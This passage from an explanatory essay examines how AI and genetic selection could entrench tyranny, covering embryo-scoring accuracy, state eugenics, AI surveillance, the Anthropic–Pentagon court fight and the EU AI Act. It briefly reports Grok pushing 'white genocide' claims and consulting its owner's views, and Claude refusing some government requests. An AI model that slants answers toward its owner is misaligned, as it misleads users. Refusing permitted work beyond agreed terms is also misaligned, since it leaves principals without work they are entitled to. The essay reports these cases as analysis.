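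If a genetic score accounts for 5% of the differences in IQ between people, choosing the best of 10 embryos gains about 3.7 points (15 × 1.54 × √0.025). If it accounts for 33%, the gain is about 9.4 points, so explaining more than six times as much of the difference raises the gain only about two and a half times.

Early estimates differed mostly because researchers assumed different scores. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, put the gain from choosing the best of 10 embryos at about 11.5 IQ points, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 50%. They were estimating what might become possible, but still expected the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing score that accounted for 4.3% of the differences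 in IQ in a group of young Greek men. They simulated embryos from real people's DNA and found an average gain of about 3 points with 10 embryos and 2.5 points with 5 embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF.

An average gain does not guarantee a gain for any one child. Karavani and colleagues estimated that even in an optimistic case, where the chosen child's expected IQ was 106, the child had about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also studied 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

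Scores have improved since. Herasight, an American embryo selection company, reports one that accounts for 16.4% of the differences between unrelated people on a short reasoning test. It predicts less well between siblings because scores also pick up family background. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up genes that were just more common in well-off groups. Those genes can't help parents choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same family. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and found a weaker link, equivalent to an *R*² of about 12.6%. That gives a gain of 5.8 points when choosing from 10 embryos, or 4.4 from 5.

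The company argues that the true gain is larger, because a short test measures intelligence imperfectly. Correcting for this would raise the figure for 10 embryos to about 7.5 points. But the company has not published its full method, so outsiders can't verify the score. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a study of siblings to set an upper limit of 14% for scores of this kind, or about 6 points from 10 embryos. It adds that one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by about 8 points on average.

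Most couples would gain much less than the formula suggests, because some embryos don't survive freezing or don't implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of IVF patients. The formula gives a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among 10 embryos with a 2016 genetic score, but the modelled gain with that score was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

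Researchers built the scores mostly from people of European descent, and the scores work less well for other populations. The effect of Herasight's score on children's test results was 66% as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and 59% as large among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample included only 136 children. A government in Asia or Africa that wanted accurate scores would need a large database of its own people.

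### Better scores from bigger databases, better editors from AI

Polygenic scores have improved since 2014 more because of large databases than because of AI. The biggest studies of cognitive traits grew from fewer than 10,000 people in 2008 to more than a million in 2018. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that presents scores for disease, draws on 1.5 million people. Herasight used a neural network to fill in test results missing from its data, but its score is still a weighted sum.

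Drexel's hopes and fears rest on a newer kind of AI that treats DNA as a language. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Nvidia and others released in February 2025, was trained on almost 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. It can predict which of a person's mutations are likely to cause disease and can write new sequences. Such a model can learn from DNA alone that a mutation would break a gene, because such mutations have rarely survived evolution. But to learn which variants make people clever or obedient, someone still has to collect both DNA and measurements of the trait from a great many people. Even with that data, no algorithm can use DNA to predict differences between people that genes don't cause.

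AI has more to offer for editing genes than for choosing them. In 2024 the American company Profluent released OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor whose protein it had designed with a language model. The company's researchers reported that the editor cut human DNA at the intended places about as often as the standard editor, and much less often elsewhere.

An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose each successful edit raises IQ by 0.3 points, only a quarter of the targeted variants actually affect IQ, and every edit has a 1% chance of doing serious damage elsewhere.

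| | Today's kind of knowledge | With much better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targeted variants that are true causes | 25% | 100% |
| Edits needed to gain 6 points | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of serious damage per edit | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of serious damage to the embryo | 55% | 2% |

No responsible doctor would try the version in the middle column. The version in the right column might tempt some parents, and the number of embryos would not limit it, but nobody is close to achieving it. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, says that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away".

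Drexel thinks in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin, would come first. It works in mice, and in people it could produce hundreds or thousands of embryos per couple. But the gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. With 1,000 embryos, E(*n*) is about 3.24, so at Herasight's accuracy the gain would be about 12 points, roughly twice the gain from 10 embryos. The obstacle is laboratory biology, and AI would help only to the extent that it sped up that research.

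### Companies, investors and the law in 2026

Parents can already buy embryo scores. Mother Jones (2026) describes several of the companies:

| Company | What it does or plans | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | Screens embryos for hundreds of conditions and traits, including IQ, for a few thousand dollars on top of IVF | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund led its $3.5 million first round |
| Orchid | Screens for disease, autism and intellectual disability, but says it doesn't screen for IQ | A Thiel-funded fellowship launched its founder's career |
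| Herasight | Screens for disease and predicts IQ | |
| Preventive | Researches embryo editing to prevent disease | $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband |
| Manhattan Genomics | Aims to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease | Undisclosed |
| Bootstrap Bio | Wanted to edit embryos, with a particular interest in intelligence | Closed for lack of funding |

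Nucleus advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". Its own simulations, which have not been peer reviewed, suggest that choosing among embryos lowers the risk of several common diseases by 27 to 67%. Percentages like these can mislead. *Science fictions* gives the example of obesity, which it defines as a body mass index above 40. Choosing among 10 embryos would lower the index by only about one point, yet the risk of obesity would fall by nearly 45%, because so many obese people are just above the cutoff. Someone with an index of 40 has almost the same health problems as someone with an index of 41. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most data on polygenic screening come from models rather than clinical results.

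The number of customers is small. Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples who had used Genomic Prediction, an early provider, in the low hundreds by 2024. IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births. If every child born through IVF gained 5.8 IQ points, the average for their generation would rise by about 0.15 points. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for selection, because it is expensive, painful and often fails.

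No American law regulates which traits companies may test embryos for. Britain's regulator does not let clinics choose embryos by polygenic score, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were asking for their embryos' raw data and sending it to an American company. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and China all prohibit editing embryos to make babies, according to Mother Jones. Congress also bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide where American research goes. The companies Preventive and Manhattan Genomics say they want only to prevent disease, but Fyodor Urnov, who works on gene editing at Berkeley, told the magazine that the real purpose of such companies is "baby improvement".

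### A state that selects its subjects

In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes a passage from his 2008 chapter about a regime that tests people's genes for disloyalty instead of searching for disloyal thoughts. A mild version would keep people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking out of the ruling party. A harsher one would sterilise or kill them, or abort them before birth. The most advanced regime would breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks this would soon make it extremely unlikely that a secret sceptic could rise to the top. He believes earlier totalitarian regimes became milder when secret sceptics came to lead them.

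How well this would work depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose scepticism follows a bell curve, one citizen in ten is sceptical enough to be dangerous, and the party rejects the half of its applicants with the worst genetic scores.

| The genetic score accounts for | Dangerous sceptics among those admitted |
|---|---|
| nothing | 10% |
| 5% of differences in scepticism | about 7% |
| 40% of differences in scepticism | just under 2% |

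Twin studies suggest that genes account for very roughly 40% of the differences in political attitudes, so the last row shows about the best that any genetic test could do. Current genetic scores for behaviour are closer to the middle row at best. A party that used them to turn away half its recruits would gain so little that it would do better to read recruits' messages. The advantage of genetic tests is early warning, since a state could test a baby years before the child could express any political views.

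A regime that wants loyal people might also end up selecting for conformity instead. Conformists support a ruler while everyone else seems to, and may desert him just as readily once others do. A party made up of them could be very stable and then collapse suddenly.

Compulsion would remove some of the obstacles that hold parents back. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a technique in which scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat. This would fit many generations of breeding into much less time than a child takes to grow up. Nobody can do this with human cells yet. Gwern guesses that it would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which is too much for most couples to pay for embryos of their own, so parents might have to raise children unrelated to them. Most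 parents would hate that, but their objections wouldn't stop the regime Caplan describes. Spread over a million children, $100 million is $100 each. But the state would still need a million pregnancies, so it would have to either force women to carry them or use artificial wombs, which don't exist.

Drexel thinks China is the country to watch. The Chinese government says it aims to improve the "quality" of its population, and under the one-child policy officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. BGI, a large Chinese genetics company with heavy state support, has looked for the genetic basis of IQ. Its president says he forbids employees to have children with birth defects, and claims that none of their 1,400 children has had a serious one. At the American rate of about 3%, 1,400 births would include around 40 babies with birth defects, some of them mild. If his claim is true,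 his staff have probably been testing their pregnancies thoroughly, knowing what their employer wants. Drexel suggests that cheap prenatal tests could make it practical to require testing of everyone.

China's record on gene editing is mixed. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, the People's Daily praised him, but after an international outcry a court sent him to prison for three years. Mother Jones reports that new Chinese rules in 2025 made it possible to work on human reproductive cells under the supervision of health officials. None of this is evidence of a programme to breed cleverer or more obedient citizens.

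Mass collection of DNA is better documented. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the authorities in Xinjiang were taking DNA samples from all residents aged 12 to 65, sometimes during free health checks. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that police across China were building a database covering tens of millions of men. These police profiles record a few dozen markers that identify a man and his male relatives, so they are useless for polygenic scores. But police who kept the blood could read the rest of the DNA later. BGI's prenatal tests, which millions of women have taken, are closer to what a eugenic programme would need. In 2018 scientists used data from such tests on 141,431 Chinese women to find genetic variants linked to height and weight. A 2021 Reuters investigation, which Drexel cites, found that BGI had worked with the Chinese army on its test. BGI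 has denied giving the authorities data from the test for national security purposes.

### Parents who buy advantages

The molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined a hereditary elite without a dictator in *Remaking Eden* (1997). In his scenario, a tenth of Americans in 2350 are "GenRich", carrying genes added over generations. They run business, the media and the professions, and the rest, called "Naturals", work for them. The two groups seldom intermarry and eventually can't have children together.

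Whether bought advantages would become fixed ranks like these depends heavily on whom the rich marry. Suppose each generation of rich parents adds 6 IQ points to their children by selection. If they marry only one another, the gap grows by 6 points every generation until they run out of useful gene variants. If half of them marry outsiders, the average child inherits three-quarters of the existing gap plus the 6 points from selection, and the gap levels off at 24. If they all marry outsiders, it levels off at 12. Those are still large differences, but the groups would be less distinct, since many people would have one enhanced parent or grandparent. Apartheid's rulers banned marriage between the races they had defined, and a genetic elite that wanted to stay separate might need a similar law.

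Philosophers have mostly debated parents' choices on other grounds. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas argued that a child can reject her upbringing but not her genes, and he feared that a child whose genes were designed would no longer see herself as the author of her own life or as her designers' equal. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel thought that the drive to control a child's traits makes parents less willing to accept the child they get. He also expected solidarity to weaken, since people share with the unlucky partly because they know their own talents are luck, and they might stop if talent looked like something sensible parents had paid for.

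In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Nicholas Agar defended parents' freedom to choose their children's genes. He argued that the old eugenics was wrong because the state imposed one idea of a good human being. Parents are already allowed to try to shape their children through schools and diet, and he saw no reason to treat genes differently, provided that parents didn't narrow the lives open to the child. Julian Savulescu had gone further in 2001, arguing that parents who can choose have a moral obligation to pick the child likely to have the best life, though he wanted to persuade parents rather than force them.

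Savulescu's position is easier to turn into state policy than Agar's. Robert Sparrow objects in *A not so new eugenics* that if the best outcomes are what matter, it is hard to explain why the state should let parents choose badly. A government that accepted Savulescu's position could start with subsidies and advice and still believe it was respecting choice. Israel already pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs, and forces nobody to use them. *Eugenics Under the Flag of Choice*, in First Things, discusses an interview in which Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, stresses that her company imposes nothing on anyone. Her interviewer, Ross Douthat, doubts that this would last once people came to see having a child without screening as irresponsible.

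Caplan and his colleague Daniel Klein have argued about where genetic selection would lead. Caplan holds that parental choice and government control are both slippery slopes, but that they end in different places. He argues that parents want different things, so their choices would lead to a healthier and cleverer version of today's varied population, whereas governments would be tempted to move from screening out violent temperaments to screening out dissent. Klein (2015), in *Apprehensions over Designer Babies*, would worry even if governments stayed out, but he doesn't expect them to. Governments intervened in schooling, and if political disposition is partly genetic, he thinks they would intervene in designing babies too. Caplan replies in *Designer Babies Are Nothing to Fear* that people in Western societies see government control of reproduction as totalitarian and are repelled by *Buck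 v. Bell*.

That fairly describes current opinion, but voters in Western democracies have tolerated such laws before. Caplan's reply is also no reassurance to people in countries where the government already controls births.

### Slow generations, idle talent and bad science

A baby conceived in late 2026 will turn 25 in 2052, whereas AI developers replace their best systems every few months. An elected politician would be long out of office before a eugenic programme produced its first adults. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue for embryo editing, hopes that cleverer people will work out how to control AI. His plan makes sense only because he thinks there is probably enough time for them to grow up. Mother Jones reports that he puts the chance of AI turning on humanity by 2050 at about 20%. If advanced AI arrives much sooner, it will have determined who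 holds power before any designed child can vote. A government could avoid the delay by testing living people, as in Caplan's mild version, or by sterilising them, and a regime that expected to last for centuries could simply wait.

Advanced AI would also remove much of the reason to want clever subjects. An extra 6 or even 60 IQ points would earn a person little. Silver's GenRich owed their position to being better at valuable jobs, but if AI did those jobs, the people on top would be whoever owned or commanded it. A ruler with loyal machines would have less reason to choose or edit human genes for loyalty. Hereditary rank could still matter as a mark of status, as noble birth did after nobles had stopped being useful in war. A ruler who believed in improving the race could also pursue eugenics without an economic reason.

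Doubts about accuracy offer people the least protection, since bad genetics didn't stop the sterilisation programmes of the twentieth century. A genetic score could make a new programme look more scientific without making it much more accurate. Capalbo and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of people and a score that identifies people at three times the average risk. Only 30% of those identified would ever develop the disease, so if a state sterilised them all, 70% of its victims would never have had it.

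A government can control births without genetic testing. In Xinjiang, officials chose which women to target by where they lived, their ethnicity and how many children they had. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that births in two mostly Uyghur prefectures had fallen by more than 60% between 2015 and 2018, as officials fitted women with contraceptive devices, sterilised some and detained parents for having too many children. The Chinese government says it applies the same family planning rules to every ethnic group.

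## Who is expected to build such a regime: rival states, elected governments or AI companies

Writers on AI and tyranny most often name the Chinese government, whose officials limited births in Xinjiang, as the danger. Others worry more about elected governments or the companies that build the most capable AI. The fourth premise, that someone able to use AI for total control would do so, requires someone with both the means and the motive, and these three candidates differ greatly in how much of each they have.

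### A rival autocracy

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued at length that China is the main danger. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and shares the worry that it would free autocrats from relying on human helpers. He fears four tools in particular:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
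- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read all communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **Propaganda.** A personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and shape all of their opinions.
- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck" could plan a country's diplomacy and wars, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

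The second and third go far beyond what existing surveillance and persuasion systems have achieved. Amodei is writing about much stronger AI, so their record doesn't refute him, but it gives him little support.

He ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him:

| Rank | Who | Why he worries | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | It is second in AI, autocratic, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | A shortage of advanced chips |
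| 2 | Democracies with leading AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round its own safeguards | Laws and norms, which are eroding in some countries |
| 3 | Other undemocratic countries with large data centres | They could seize the data centres | They can't build frontier models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They control the models and reach huge numbers of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

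Amodei's main recommendation is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China. He thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the most important period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. Democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He expects this to gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

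There is some evidence that chips matter this much. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But a chip shortage would do more to prevent conquest abroad than repression at home. Reading a whole population's messages is already cheap, and much of the policing platform in Xinjiang seems to run on simple rules. Within its own borders, China's government could build much of the regime Amodei describes with the chips it has.

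*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to the essay, makes a related criticism. It finds it strange that Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI, yet makes this part of his case for helping the United States build new weapons. It is hard to see how the weapons would help the Chinese people. Amodei would answer that a coalition of democracies with far better AI could contain autocracies and limit what they do to their subjects, but he doesn't explain how it could contain a country with nuclear weapons or limit how that country treats its people.

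Amodei's policy could also speed up the race it is meant to win. He wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily and to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. A Chinese leader who read that would have a good reason to build powerful AI as fast as possible, and to treat opposition at home as a foreign plot. Amodei thinks autocracies would race anyway and that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. If he is right, his policy does little harm, but it would miss a chance to slow the race if Chinese leaders were willing to slow down in return for American restraint.

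The Cold War offers evidence for both views. The Soviet Union largely kept to agreed limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count. But it also signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. AI falls somewhere between the two, since satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

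Amodei also has a commercial interest in this debate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his support for the controls is weak evidence that they are wise. His warnings about democratic governments and AI companies are harder to explain by commercial interest.

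Amodei's ranking also depends on the kind of regime one fears. For a regime inside one country, China is the obvious candidate, because it already has the surveillance and the camps and has no elections. But Amodei also fears that a lead in AI could make whoever holds it unbeatable, and by his own account the United States has the best AI. The US government and California's AI companies would then be closest to that position.

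### How an elected government could stay within the law

Elected governments have less practice at repression, but they could begin it without a coup. Amodei writes that the American government could probably record every public conversation, such as those on a street corner, without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

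Governments can also buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. But phone apps collect location data for advertisers, and that data is on sale. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that American immigration agencies were buying it to find people. The National Security Agency confirmed in a letter published in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet use. The House of Representatives passed a bill that April to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

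A government that wanted to use these powers against its critics could buy location data for everyone's phones, see which phones were at a protest, and identify most of the owners from where the phones are at night. Human analysts could do this for a few hundred people, while AI could do it for everyone and add what they have posted online. The government would then need a lawful way to hurt these critics.

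A government could punish its critics by enforcing existing laws selectively. Suppose that 5% of tax returns contain an error serious enough for a penalty, and that the authorities normally audit one return in 200. Among 20,000 critics, they would audit 100 and penalise 5. If AI checked all 20,000 returns, they would penalise 1,000 people, all of whom had broken the rules. Courts can strike down selective enforcement, but in criminal cases American defendants have to show that prosecutors spared similar people before they can see the government's files. Journalists might notice that critics were being audited at 200 times the normal rate, but only if the figures were public.

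Something similar has already happened to non-citizens. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government said it was enforcing immigration law against supporters of terrorism. In September a federal judge ruled that a wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Nobody outside the government knows how much AI contributed.

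The case also supports the usual reply that democracies have courts and elections to stop such actions. But these checks work slowly. People can lose a visa or a job long before a judge rules in their favour, and by then others will have learned to keep quiet.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in court over what a government may lawfully do with AI. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative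 commentary. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

So the two sides said they opposed the same things but disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid them. The department also complained of much wider restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, who told CNBC in November that Anthropic barred customers from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development.

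On 3 March Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws, a step the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the results differed largely because the two laws are worded differently.

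| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate them |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
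| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to CNN, as quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In Washington, the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused some requests from government researchers, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the military version of Claude once it was in use, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

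The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law concerned the company's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

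The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

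This shows that a promise of "lawful" use gives little protection where the law permits so much, though it doesn't show that the department was planning to spy on Americans. An agency that bought location data on millions of people and had AI analyse it might be acting lawfully, but many people would still call that mass surveillance.

The department has a reasonable argument too. Commanders need to know that their software will work during an operation, and a company that can veto a lawful operation has power that voters did not give it. If Congress banned AI surveillance of this kind, the military would have to obey the law regardless of its suppliers' views. Amodei says he would support such a law, or even a constitutional amendment.

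The ruling weakens the idea that AI trained to refuse orders could take the place of soldiers who refuse them. The majority treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason to leave such restrictions out. A government can also turn to another supplier. Within days of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, though it said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Refusing did not ruin Anthropic, though it might have ruined a smaller company. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report.

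### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, bans eight AI practices. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Article 5 bans | Main exceptions or conditions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they act against their interests | The ban covers only techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
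| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | The same |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | The ban covers only scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
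| Building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or cameras | None |
| Reading emotions at work or in schools | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Some labelling and sorting of lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes |

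For the last of these, a country must pass a law allowing it, and police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

Several of these bans match things the authorities have done in Xinjiang and Moscow. But the act doesn't apply to systems that a state uses only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an intelligence service that monitored dissidents. Other European human rights law would still apply. Article 5 also doesn't ban police from running facial recognition on recordings, although a separate article sets conditions for that.

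In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended, so that they could be fined. Critics said this broke the EU's AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the police identified people live or from recordings. In June, a crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000 marched through Budapest anyway. A law like the AI Act restrains officials who want to obey it and lets judges act against those who don't, but it wouldn't stop a government that had already taken control of its courts.

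### AI companies and the charge of eugenics

A third group of critics is most worried about the people who build AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be part of one of the movements they criticise, set out this view in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
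- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Modern cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

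Many of those who warn about permanent dictatorship, including 80,000 Hours, Bostrom and MacAskill, have close ties to these movements, so the charge applies to some of them as well as to the people who build AI.

Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism back to eugenics. Some early eugenicists hoped to transcend humanity. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. From around 1990, a new generation of transhumanists looked to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, which might transform people within one generation. At an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and Gebru said she was surprised by how direct the link to eugenics was.

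In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres that draws on the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres found the same people in several of the movements, a fixation on IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. They also count tens of billions of dollars in funding from current and former billionaires such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people working on it don't share them. A statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, claims that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power while their makers talk about safety.

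They recommend building AI for well-defined purposes, because engineers can test whether such a system is safe. Nobody can design a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Readers can judge this advice separately from the history.

The charge has since spread. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes researchers who claim that all concerns about controlling advanced AI are rooted in eugenics and are therefore less legitimate. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these movements hope to liberate does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

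An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson named the standard deviation. Both tools work. Similarly, Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether AI could help a dictator or escape human control. Origins are better evidence of people's attitudes, since a movement can pass on its prejudices along with its ideas. The evidence of such prejudice is real but hard to weigh. Nick Bostrom, for example, sent a racist email to an Extropian mailing list in 1996 and apologised for it in 2023. Such statements show that some prominent members held these views, but it would take a survey comparing members with similar people elsewhere to show that the views are unusually common.

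The groups also disagree with each other. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI will cost lives. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions most people would find odd, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Torres thinks this shared vision matters most, and says the two camps differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But that difference leads one side to build the technology and the other to try to stop it. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

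The claim that the seven movements drive the race to build AGI is partly right historically. Investors from these movements, including Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, led Anthropic's early funding rounds. But the much larger sums that followed came from companies such as Amazon and Google, which expect to make money. DeepSeek, which has no known connection with Californian transhumanists, also says it is trying to build AGI. The race would probably continue even if everyone in the seven movements changed their minds.

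Building AGI isn't eugenics in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't change anyone's inherited traits. AI investors who fund embryo-testing companies have a more direct link to eugenics, though funding a test that parents can choose is very different from ruling a country. *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, 2026) reviews a book that makes a related case and describes AI systems as engines of discrimination. That claim can be tested by looking at what the systems do to people, without settling whose ideas influenced whom.

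A simpler reason to worry about AI companies is that a few people decide how their products behave. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. People noticed both cases, but they might not notice a subtler change.

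A company's board is not a reliable safeguard. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had that power because OpenAI needed them, and they would have less of it if AI took over their work. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

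A company would still find it hard to rule a country by itself, since it has no police, courts or army. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the state is more powerful for now. A company that supplied AI to a willing government would be more dangerous than one acting alone, because together they would have both the technology and the means to enforce their rule.

### Leaders who would want it
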